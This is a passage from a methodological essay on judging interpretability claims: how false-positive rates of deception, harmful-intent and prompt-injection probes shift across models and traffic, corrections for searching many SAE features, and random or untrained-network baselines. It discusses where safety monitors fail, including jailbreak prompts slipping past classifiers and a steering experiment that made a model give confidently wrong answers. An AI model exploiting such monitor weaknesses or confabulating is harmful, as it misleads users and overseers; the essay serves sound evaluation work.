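| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 91% / 0.7% | 131 | 97% / 1.23% | 79 |

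On short prompts, the first three probes are almost equally good. On long ones, the third fires on most ordinary prompts, as maximum pooling tends to do when there are more tokens. The first has the lowest false-positive rate on long prompts, but only because it rarely fires at all, even on attacks. Kramár and colleagues selected the last probe for further study. It fires on 6.7% of harmless short questions about security, roughly ten times its rate on ordinary prompts, so it is only about 14 times as likely to fire on an attack as on legitimate security work.

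SAE features don't seem to solve this problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped in 2025 that a classifier built from a few SAE features would transfer better than an ordinary probe, because it would have less room to learn accidental differences between datasets. They tested this on detecting harmful intent in prompts. The new data included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards) and harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as repeating the text in capitals. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new data, where the ordinary probe was nearly perfect.

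The comparison may slightly overstate the ordinary probe's advantage. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless training prompts, and removed those differences before the test. Otherwise, the probe might have learned the formatting. Training the SAE further on chat data also closed about half of the gap. Still, a handful of SAE features with good rates on one pair of datasets may not have good rates on another.

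A false-positive rate can change even when the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. They warn against attributing this difference to the kind of update, because the two groups also differed in how the models received their prompts.

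In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, even with a perfect hit rate, a firing would multiply the odds that a prompt is harmful by less than 7. The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, so checking the area alone would have missed the problem. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Rerunning stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine of the first comparisons.

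### Flag rates in live traffic

An operator usually knows how often a monitor fires in live traffic but not how many inputs contain the concept. The firing rate still puts a ceiling on precision. Correct firings can't outnumber the inputs with the concept, so

precision ≤ prevalence ÷ overall firing rate

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a firing rate of this kind for a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their experiments, the researchers set probe thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chats. The production system instead uses its probe as a first filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged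 0.05%.

Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so neither figure is a false-positive rate. But if one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of the final flags and 0.02% of the probe's flags could be correct. The probe's many false alarms are tolerable because each one triggers only a second check, not a refusal.

Kale and Vishwanath estimate how much follow-up checking is needed for probes that look for malicious instructions in the web pages, emails and files an agent reads. They assume that 1% of these items contain an attack. At its default threshold, a probe trained in the standard way flags 315,000 of every million items for a second check, compared with 74,000 for one trained on additional harmless examples that closely resemble attacks. Since only 10,000 of every million items contain attacks, precision is at most 3.2% for the first probe and 13.5% for the second.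 At one second per check, checking the flagged items takes about 88 hours for the first probe and 21 hours for the second.

At a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal items from the applications used in training, both probes need about the same number of checks. But the standard probe still flags 22% of harmless text laid out like an attack, compared with 2% for the other probe. If such text became common, the standard probe's false alarms would rise sharply.

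### Which number to put first

Precision is what a monitor's user needs to know, so it is a good figure to lead with. Bricken and colleagues emphasized it for a different reason, to rule out that their feature responds to several unrelated things. A feature that fires almost exclusively on one rare script can't be responding to much else. But a precision figure applies only to one mix of inputs. Kale and Vishwanath note that their 1% attack rate is close to an estimate for resumes but higher than estimates for web pages. At one attack in 10,000 items, the better probe's precision would be at most about 0.15%. The hours of checking would barely change, because nearly all of them go to false alarms.

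A reader can instead combine the two rates with the prevalence in a new setting to estimate how often a firing there is correct. This works under what statisticians call label shift, where the proportion of deceptive inputs changes but deceptive and honest inputs each look the same as before. Moving a monitor to a new product usually changes the inputs themselves, as it did for the Gemini probe whose false-positive rate went from 1% to 82%.

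Neither the hit rate nor the background rate is safe to carry over unchecked, but the background rate is easier to check because it almost equals the firing rate on unlabeled traffic when the concept is rare. If one prompt in a thousand is deceptive, the deception feature's firing rate is 3.08% and its background rate is 3%. That difference is too small to estimate prevalence from, since the interval for the background rate runs from 2.1% to 4.3%. To find the precision, the operator can have people label a random sample of the firings. If 8 of 300 are deceptive, precision is about 2.7%. Prevalence is then the precision times the firing rate, divided by the hit rate, which comes to about 0.1% if the hit rate still holds.

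Narrowing a concept can make high precision harder to achieve. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends separate probes for specific kinds of deception, partly because they can achieve higher precision. In its main example, a matched probe raised the area under the ROC curve on one dataset from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697. But this metric doesn't account for prevalence, and a specific kind of deception is rarer than deception in general. If one deceptive prompt in 20 is of the chosen kind, the likelihood ratio has to be about 20 times higher to keep precision the same.

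A claim about what a feature stands for should first give the two firing rates and name the comparison set. A claim about a monitor should also give its precision at a stated prevalence. For the deception feature, the claim would read, "fires on 82% of deceptive prompts and 3% of prompts from ordinary use; if one prompt in 1,000 is deceptive, 2.7% of firings are correct." Readers who expect a different prevalence can then recalculate the last figure.

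## When the feature was found by searching many features

The deception feature's two rates are easy to interpret if the researcher chose the feature before counting its firings. More often, she runs target texts and random texts through an SAE, scores every feature and reports the best one. Even a large gap between that feature's two rates may then be luck, because she picked it from thousands.

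### How many features fit by chance

Suppose an SAE has 32,768 features, and each fires on 30% of all texts, independently of the other features and of what the texts are about. None of them has anything to do with deception. The researcher looks for features that fire on at least 8 of her 10 deceptive texts. The chance that any one feature does so is the sum of its chances of firing on exactly 8, 9 and 10:

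45 × 0.3⁸ × 0.7² + 10 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7 + 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.00159

Multiplying by 32,768 gives about 52 features that she should expect to pass by chance. She could report any of them as firing on at least 80% of deceptive texts and 30% of others. That result would be good evidence if she had picked the feature in advance, because it would then have only about a one-in-600 probability of happening by chance. Increasing the number of deceptive texts to 20, with the same 80% requirement, reduces the expected number of chance finds to 0.2.

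Real features fire at very unequal rates. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how often a TopK SAE selects each of its features. The average was 12.5% of tokens, but about three quarters of the features were selected on fewer than 1.25%, so the remaining quarter must average about 50%. The following table shows how much such differences matter.

| Firing rates of the 32,768 features | Average rate | Expected number that fire on at least 8 of 10 texts |
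|---|---|---|
| All at 30% | 30% | 52 |
| Half at 10%, half at 50% | 30% | 896 |
| 99% at 1%, the rest at 70% | 1.7% | 125 |

Nearly all the chance finds in the last two rows are features that fire often. The average firing rate therefore poorly predicts how many chance finds to expect, and the researcher needs to compare each feature with its own background rate.

Correlation between features doesn't change the expected number of chance finds, but it makes the actual number much harder to predict. With 32,768 independent features at 30%, most searches would find between 38 and 66 by chance. If the features came in groups of 100 that always fired together, 59% of searches would find none and the rest would find at least 100. A hundred related features that all fire on the deceptive texts may therefore be a single coincidence.

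### Why the winner's rates look too good

Selection also makes features that do respond to the concept look better than they are. Suppose 200 independent features each have a true hit rate of 70%. On a sample of 100 deceptive prompts, the feature that fires most often will fire on 82 on average. If all 200 also have a true background rate of 5%, the lowest rate among them on 1,000 random prompts will be about 3.2%. A search for both a high hit rate and a low background rate tends to pick features that were lucky on both sets. A feature with both of these extreme rates would appear to have a likelihood ratio of 26, when the true ratio is 14. The confidence intervals described earlier don't correct for this, because they assume that the researcher chose the feature without looking at these counts.

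To solve this problem, the researcher fixes the feature, threshold and counting rule, then measures both rates on new deceptive prompts and new random prompts. The luck that got the feature selected doesn't carry over to new prompts. Of the 52 chance finds above, on average only 0.08 would fire on at least 8 of 10 new deceptive texts. Both sets have to be new, because reusing the old random prompts would make the measured background rate too low. If the prompts come from templates, the new ones should come from new templates.

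If a researcher's first candidate feature fails on the fresh sample and she tries others on it until one passes, the sample has become part of the search and no longer provides an independent check. She can test five candidates on it if she reports all five results and corrects for running five tests.

Some recent studies include this separation in their design. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to name the features and 20% to test the names.

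The keys feature from GPT-2 ranked first on the original prompts, but in four of the five new prompt sets that Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated, one of three other features ranked first instead. All three had been in the original top ten, where Cohen's d ranged only from 2.66 to 2.93, so the original first place was nearly a tie.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi had also corrected for the size of their search, using Holm's method. Each feature's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature has no link to failure. Holm's method compares the smallest of the 24,576 p-values with 0.05/24,576, the next with 0.05/24,575, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false find below 5%. They preferred it to more lenient methods because they planned to interpret each surviving feature by hand.

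The keys feature passed easily, and it should have, because its link to failure in those prompts was not due to chance. But finding out that the link came from a single word requires a better comparison set, since neither a correction for chance nor fresh prompts from the same templates can reveal it.

### An example with ten texts per category

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a post written for the forum LessWrong, describes a search on a very small sample. The forum's automated screening rejected the post, and its author calls the project a learning exercise, so the results deserve little weight. But it describes the search clearly enough for a reader to work out what results chance alone could produce.

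The author collected ten texts in each of seven categories, including Python code, mathematics and web addresses, and ran them through GPT-2 and SAEs with 24,576 features at each of four layers. For each category and layer, the author took the five features with the highest peak activation on the category's ten texts and scored them:

score = texts in the category with activation above 5 − texts outside it with activation above 5

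If the best of the five scored above zero, the category had a "specialist". Every category had one at every layer.

This standard is easy to meet because the author chose the candidates and scored them on the same texts. A feature scores 1 if it passes the threshold on one text in the category and on none of the other 69. Four of the seven categories had scores of only 1 or 2. If each of the five candidates passed the threshold on one text in the category and on one of the other 69 at random, at least one candidate would score 2 about half the time.

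The categories for mathematics, Python and social media posts had scores between 5 and 10, which luck can't easily explain. If a candidate passes the threshold on one text in the category and on four others at random, the chance that all four are also in the category is about 1 in 7,000. These features evidently respond to something in their categories. The author looked at individual tokens and found that the mathematics feature fired on operators such as + and = in any context, and the Python feature fired on punctuation such as "):".

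The author found almost no specialists at first, then corrected two errors in how the code averaged activations and found all seven. Both corrections seem sound, but the final scores come from the same 70 texts that prompted the corrections. Testing on ten new texts per category would have been an easy further check. The author reports moderate confidence in the methods and low confidence that the findings extend to larger models.

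### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

A researcher can measure how good the best feature would look by chance, even without fresh texts. The maximum-statistic permutation test does this in five steps:

1. Score every feature on the real labels, "target" and "random", and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts, keeping the number of each the same.
3. Repeat the whole search with the shuffled labels and record the best score, whichever feature it belongs to.
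4. Do this hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Compare the real best score with the collection of shuffled best scores.

The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles whose best score equals or beats the real one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the activations but keeps each text's activations together. The features keep their unequal firing rates and their correlations, so the researcher doesn't need to model either. Among the 32,768 independent features above, the best one would fire on at least 9 of 10 target texts in 99% of shuffles, and on all 10 in about 18%, so even a feature that fired on all 10 would not meet the usual 5% standard.

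Step 3 has to include every choice the researcher made by looking at the labels. If she tried four layers and three thresholds and kept the best combination, she has to do the same for each shuffle. If she also read through the top features and picked one that sounded like deception, she can't easily repeat that step. The shuffle test can cover the scoring, but she needs fresh texts to check the feature she picked by eye.

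Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied the test to an SAE with about 32,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model. The model's answers to open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" tend to be about consciousness and reality. The researchers took 1,633 such answers that contained at least one of eight typical words, and 1,994 answers to practical requests such as recipes. For each feature, they subtracted its mean activation on the practical answers from its mean on the open-ended ones.

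The largest observed difference was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 (reported 95% interval 0.60 to 3.34) and never reached 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201, or just under 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give.

They used the raw difference because a standardized score was misleading. To rank features, they had divided each difference by the standard deviation of the differences across all features. With shuffled labels, all the differences are small, so this standard deviation is small too. Suppose it is 1 with the real labels and 0.03 with shuffled ones. The real maximum of 31.55 then becomes about 32, and a shuffled maximum of 1.43 becomes about 48. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report higher standardized scores for random labels than for real ones.

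Dividing each feature's difference by its own standard error, as a t-test does, avoids this problem. It also stops features with large activations from dominating the test, as they can with raw differences. In this study, the feature with the largest raw difference ranked 15th on the standardized score. The feature ranked first on that score had a raw difference of 11.87, still far above the shuffled interval.

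A more serious weakness is that the answers come from only 40 prompts, with about 100 answers to each. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that answers to the same prompt are not independent, and they resample whole prompts for some other results. But for the permutation test they shuffled individual answers, which makes the shuffled differences too small. Suppose a feature has an activation of 31.55 on every open-ended answer and zero on every practical one. Shuffling individual answers gives differences with a standard deviation of about 0.5, while shuffling whole prompts gives about 5. Even with whole prompts shuffled, the real difference would be six standard deviations from zero, so their result would probably survive, but a result a few times weaker might not.

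The result also supports only the modest claim that some features respond differently to talk of consciousness than to recipes. That is hardly surprising, because the researchers had sorted the answers partly by vocabulary. The test provides no evidence about whether any feature has the right name.

### Limiting the share of false finds

Holm's method and the maximum-statistic test both limit the chance of reporting even one false positive. A researcher who wants a list of promising features may accept a few false positives if most of the features are real. She can then control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features she reports.

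The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) sets out for a different kind of search. The researcher calculates a p-value for each of m features, sorts them from smallest to largest, and chooses a target rate q, such as 10%. She then finds the largest rank i for which

i-th smallest p-value ≤ (i ÷ m) × q

and reports the first i features. The rule works because, at a cutoff of t, about m × t useless features will pass by chance. If i features pass in total, the share of false ones is about m × t ÷ i, and the rule keeps this at or below q. In the earlier example, about 52 useless features fire on at least 8 of 10 deceptive texts. To report all the features that do so at a 10% target, she would need at least 522 of them.

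The guarantee holds for independent features and for some kinds of positive correlation. Only a limited number of features in a TopK SAE can be active at once, so some of their correlations are negative. A stricter version of the procedure allows for any correlation, but with 32,768 features its cutoffs are about 11 times lower.

The false discovery rate is also an average over many searches. If a group of 100 features fires together, one search may report none of them and the next may falsely report all 100. The rate doesn't apply to a hand-picked part of the list either. If 13 of 129 reported features are false and the researcher writes about the five most surprising, all five could be among the 13.

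### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without using the labels, so it can't add any information about them. She trains a single classifier on all the features and their knockoffs together, then calculates for each feature

W = size of the feature's weight − size of its knockoff's weight

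If a feature adds nothing to what the other features already reveal about the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W at or above t. The researcher picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, the 2025 preprint with the sentiment feature that fires on 74% of inputs, introduced this method to SAE research. It used 4,096 sentences from movie reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Because the method needs more texts than features, the study kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This selection didn't use the sentiment labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it leaves out 98% of the SAE's features, including most rare ones. At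 a 10% target, the method selected 129 of the 512, with a cutoff of 0.158. By the formula above, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

The preprint concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the method may miss weak features and can reject an informative feature that duplicates another.

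The 10% figure depends on an assumption about the activations. Generating valid knockoffs requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which the preprint approximates with a multivariate normal distribution. But SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the selected features is zero on about 95% of the sentences, while a knockoff drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero. Because of this mismatch, the guarantee may fail by an amount that is hard to predict. The preprint's abstract mentions the approximation, but its introduction claims that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality.

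The result also comes from one layer of one model, one dataset and one random draw of knockoffs, and another draw could select different features. The preprint reports its classifier's accuracy (77.4%) only on the sentences used in training. No independent repeat seems to have appeared by October 2026. Guo and colleagues cite the preprint but use Benjamini-Hochberg for their own selection. A useful repeat would run the method with several draws and check the selected features on new reviews. It could also shuffle the sentiment labels to see how often the method selects features when none are related to the labels.

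### What a search alone can support

Some researchers will object that exploratory work shouldn't have to meet these standards. Following up a false candidate may take only an afternoon, while a strict correction could discard real features. Target texts can also be so scarce that setting half aside would leave too few for the search.

This is a good argument for searching freely, and no correction is necessary to decide which features to study next. But the features researchers most want, those that rarely fire on other text, can pass a strict correction more easily than it might seem. If a feature fires on 0.1% of a large random set, it needs to fire on only 3 of 10 target texts to pass a correction for 32,768 features at the 5% level. A feature with a background rate of 30% fails even if it fires on all 10.

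The researcher also has to describe the search result accurately. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, uses three terms. A feature that does well in the search is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it also passes on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" if changing it then affects the model's output as expected. The table applies similar distinctions to the deception feature.

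| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This feature ranked first of 32,768 on these texts and is a candidate for deception" | The search alone |
| "At least one feature in this SAE is linked to the label" | A maximum-statistic test on the same texts |
| "Most of the features on this list are linked to the label" | Benjamini-Hochberg or knockoffs on the same texts |
| "This feature fires on 82% of deceptive prompts and 3% of others" | Fresh target and random texts |
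| "The model uses this feature when it deceives" | Experiments that change the feature |

The second and third claims need no second sample, which helps when target texts are scarce. The fourth claim needs one, because a permutation test can show that the winning feature's score is too high to be luck, but not how much luck has inflated it. With few target texts, the researcher can divide them into five parts, search on four, test the winner on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. If a different feature wins each time, the average result measures how well the search works rather than how well any one feature does.

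Even a strong statistical link between a feature and a model's behavior is a poor guide to how much the feature affects that behavior. Guo and colleagues selected features whose activations predicted a model's confidence in the right answer, then steered the model by adding each feature's direction to its activations. The feature with the strongest link had the largest effect in only 3 of 28 comparisons. When features were ranked by how sensitive the model's output was to a small change in each one, the top feature had the largest effect in 16.

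## Random features, shuffled labels and untrained networks as baselines

Shuffling the labels tests only whether a feature with no link to them could have produced a good result. Testing a different explanation requires randomizing something else. For example, if a researcher suspects that the wording of her prompts would let almost any network tell the two sets apart, she can repeat the analysis on an untrained network.

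| Random part | Fixed part | Explanation that the baseline tests |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison features | Texts, labels, network and firing rate | Any feature this active would do as well |
| The labels or concept examples | Network and activations | The method would fit any labels as well |
| The direction added to the activations | Prompts and size of the change | Any change this large would have the same effect |
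| The network's weights | Texts and method | The text and the network's design produce the result without training |
| Some of the SAE's weights | Network and texts | Training those weights adds nothing |

### Features that fire equally often

Comparison features should fire about as often overall as the deception feature, because most SAE features fire so rarely that nearly any active feature would fire on more of the deceptive prompts than they do.

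Suppose the SAE has 32,768 features, and 330 others fire on at least 82 of the deceptive prompts. That puts the deception feature in the top 1%. But 270 of the 330 also fire on most random prompts, and only the other 60 have a background rate close to the deception feature's 3%, say between 2% and 4%. If 800 features have a background rate in that range, 7.5% of them do as well as the deception feature, so its result is much less remarkable among similarly active features. She should match features by the share of prompts on which they fire, because two features that fire on equally many tokens can fire on very different numbers of prompts.

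Firing rates also affect measures of how much two features overlap. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* proposes an SAE that saves storage by letting each feature's direction use only d of the numbers in an activation vector (d out of 512 in the main experiment). To see whether this SAE finds different features from an ordinary one, the study compared the tokens on which they fire:

Jaccard index = tokens on which both features fire ÷ tokens on which at least one fires

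A feature counted as novel if its best match in the ordinary SAE had an index below 0.1. Rare features meet this criterion almost automatically, because two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens have an index of about 0.005, compared with about 0.18 for two that each fire on 30%.

The study allowed for this by drawing 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each the same size as the set the feature fires on. At d = 7, 85% of the features were novel, compared with 97% of the random sets. At d = 200, the figures were 60% and 100%. The main text describes novelty at d = 7 as well above this baseline, but the appendix figures put it below. Because random sets count as novel even more often than the real features, the 85% alone is not evidence that the features are new. The gap between 85% and 97% shows that the features overlap with ordinary ones more than their rarity alone would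 predict.

Two ordinary SAEs trained from different random starting points give a more useful comparison. By the same standard, 68% of the features in one had no match in the other. The new design therefore adds about 17 percentage points of novelty beyond what a new starting point would produce at d = 7, and none at d = 50, where 68% of features were novel.

### Random concept sets

Researchers used random comparison sets to test concepts in image networks before SAEs became popular. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called TCAV. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, a researcher trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on pictures of stripes from its activations on random pictures. The classifier gives a direction from the random pictures toward the striped ones. The TCAV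 score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

A classifier trained to separate two sets of pictures produces a direction even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier many times with different random pictures and used a t-test to check whether the scores differed consistently from 0.5, the average score for a meaningless direction.

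Meaningless directions can average 50% even if none of them scores close to 50%. Suppose the same small change in activations raises the "zebra" score most for every zebra picture. A random direction then raises that score for all of the pictures or for none, so the direction's own score is either 100% or 0%. A score of 95% for stripes would be unremarkable in such a network. The t-test has a related weakness, because the researcher chooses how many times to retrain. With enough repetitions, even an average score of 52% differs significantly from 50%.

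A better baseline is to replace the striped pictures with random ones and repeat the whole procedure, which shows how often a "concept" with no content gets an equally extreme score. A set of pictures that share an irrelevant theme, such as boats, would be a more demanding baseline, because stripes could get more extreme scores than the random sets merely because striped pictures resemble one another more than random ones do.

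### Arbitrary labels for probes

A flexible enough probe can learn to predict almost anything from activations, so its accuracy partly reflects what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If "cat" received tag 17, every "cat" in the training and test texts had tag 17.

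Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each distinct word a random tag with no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
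| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the second learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the first probe's that ELMo organizes words by part of speech.

An ordinary label shuffle gives each occurrence of a word its own random label, so nothing learned in training helps on new text and even a very flexible probe scores at chance. The control task instead gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, which measures how well the probe can memorize a label for each word.

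Other shortcuts, such as memorizing scenarios, need their own control tasks. Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on prompts from 50 scenarios, each of which is always deceptive or always honest. Every scenario appears in both her training and her test data. She can toss a coin for each scenario, label all its prompts "heads" or "tails", and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the real probe reaches 94% and the coin-toss probe reaches 90%, the real one may simply have memorized which scenarios are deceptive. Testing on new scenarios removes this shortcut, and the coin-toss probe should then fall to about 50%.

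*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to control tasks. If the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, and choosing a less accurate one for its selectivity makes the estimate worse. The paper also points out that the activations can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. This is a good objection to treating selectivity as a measure of information. But researchers who use probes usually care about how easy the information is to extract, and a large gap in accuracy between real and arbitrary labels is relevant to that.

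Selectivity also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites 2021 work showing that probes can detect information that a network encodes but doesn't use.

A random baseline can also be so easy to beat that beating it gives false reassurance. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) examined attempts to predict a word's properties, such as "bird" for "raven", from the vectors that represent words at the input of BERT, a 2018 language model. On a dataset of 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, the predictions had an F1 score of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for a baseline that filled the table of properties with random numbers.

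Herasimchyk and colleagues found that the methods used to predict these properties from the vectors could also predict random information to some degree. They concluded that the scores mostly reflect limits of the method and data, which weakens the evidence that the vectors contain the properties. Only about 0.5% of the cells in the original table are filled, and the average property belongs to fewer than three nouns. Filling the table with random numbers destroys this structure along with the meaning, so a baseline that keeps the structure would be a stricter test.

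### Random directions in steering

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations:

steered activation = activation + c × direction

The direction has length 1, so c determines the size of the change, and a negative c suppresses the feature. A large enough change in any direction disrupts the output, so the usual baseline is a change of the same size in a random direction.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this baseline on Qwen3-1.7B. They suppressed three features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them with c = −500 left recipes and car repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three together, some answers kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes, such as a recipe that listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

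The three directions sum to a vector of length 1.91, so with c = −500 the total change has a length of about 955. For the baseline, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions with c = −1,000. Both kinds of change made the activations 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turned them by the same angle (a cosine of 0.64 with the original). An automatic detector found codes in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed (9.7%) and in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions (0.25%). Codes were most common in recipes, so the comparison is clearest for the recipe prompt alone, where the detector found them in 4 of 12 answers with the features suppressed and 2 of 400 with random directions.

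However, the random directions reduced the variety of words in the answers to 65% of its normal level, as did suppressing one feature with a change of this size. Suppressing all three features reduced it to 56%. A researcher who measured only word variety would have found little difference between features and random directions.

Even steering in a random direction should do some damage. While the model was writing its answers, its activations had an average length of about 840, so a change of 1,000 was larger than the activation itself. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction also overlaps slightly with almost every direction that later layers use. Comparing a feature with random directions therefore shows whether the feature has a distinctive effect, but measuring how much damage the feature or a random direction does requires a separate run without steering.

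Random directions differ from features in more than length, because training has fitted each feature's direction to patterns in the activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore tested five other groups of three features that were active on practical prompts but had no special link to the philosophical answers. The sum of the directions in each group had nearly the same length as the sum for the original three. None of the 360 answers contained the codes. But depending on the group, 8.3% to 54.2% of answers broke down in simpler ways, such as repeating a word many times, compared with 4.2% for the original three features.

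The original group was the mildest of the six by that general measure of damage. It stands out only for one specific kind of damage, which the detector may be better at finding in the original group than in the others. One of the detector's two patterns is "Vc." followed by a number, as in the tomato recipe, so it could miss equally meaningless codes in other forms. A fairer test would have raters judge answers from all the groups without knowing which features the researchers had suppressed.

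A feature group can also beat random groups by a wide margin without having the intended effect. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) reports on SAE features that distinguish names a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model knows from names it doesn't. The aim was to improve the model's judgment about when to refuse. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an area under the ROC curve of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on refusals. Switching off the top 200 features (0.3% of the SAE) had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of switching off random groups of 200.

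Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were correct. For names the model knew, the share of incorrect answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct answers had dropped from 8% to zero. If the remaining responses were refusals, the model was refusing these names less often, which would be an improvement if its answers were correct, but they were all wrong. Vicentino calls this induced confabulation.

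The comparison with random groups ruled out the possibility that removing any 200 features would have the same effect. Determining whether the effect was useful required checking the answers themselves. Random groups may also be a weak baseline, because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so switching off 200 random ones may change almost nothing. Groups of features that are as active on the same prompts as the features being tested would be a stricter baseline.

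### Untrained networks

Researchers usually assume that an interpretable feature reflects something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on four altered versions:

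- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the trained model with every set of weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each input token's embedding

In the last version, a word has a different random representation each time it appears, so no feature should have a consistent meaning. Heap and colleagues used this version to check that the scores could fall to chance.

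They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. On the largest model, scores for the trained network and the first three altered versions overlapped across layers, while scores for the version with noise as input stayed close to chance. The SAEs also reproduced the activations with broadly similar accuracy for the trained and randomized networks.

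In the smallest models, the randomized networks had relatively low scores, so the overlap wasn't universal. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer networks. They also note that another group had found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that text may be special because many of its concepts, such as unusual words, are naturally rare.

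They also found a difference that the interpretability scores didn't reflect. They measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized networks, the spread tended to be lower and didn't increase in the same way, so their features responded mostly to one or a few tokens.

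Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason why an untrained network might have interpretable features. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active concepts:

x = Dz

The columns of D are the concepts' directions, and z lists how active each concept is, with most entries at zero. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix of random weights W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The multiplication changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same, so an SAE may still be able to find the same concepts. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps could preserve this kind of structure or strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains their results for language models.

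An untrained network is a useful baseline for the deception feature. Suppose the researcher runs the same search on an untrained copy of her model and finds a feature that fires on 64% of new deceptive prompts and 4% of new random ones, because it responds to the token "secret". Its likelihood ratio is 16, compared with 27 for the original feature. Much of the original result could then come from differences in vocabulary between the two sets, which even an untrained network can detect. The original feature's rates would still be correct, and the feature might still be useful for monitoring similar text, but the rates would be weaker evidence that the model had learned a concept of deception.

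### Autoencoders with random parts

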